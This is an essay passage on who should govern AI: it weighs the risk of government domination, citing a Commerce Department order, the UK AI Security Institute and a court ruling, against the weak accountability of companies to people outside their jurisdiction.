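The strongest objection to the case for public authority is that governments can dominate people too, as the Commerce Department's sudden order against Claude Fable 5 suggests. Governments also sometimes exercise power without much public consent. For example, British ministers created the AI Security Institute without legislation, and its remit changed twice in 15 months.

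Courts and elections can correct some abuses of public power, as the district court did when it ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon. A company's customers and neighbours have no comparable way to overrule its board. But these checks work best for people who live under the government they constrain. A patient in Kenya, for example, cannot vote in California or Brussels, even if an AI-assisted attack hits their hospital.
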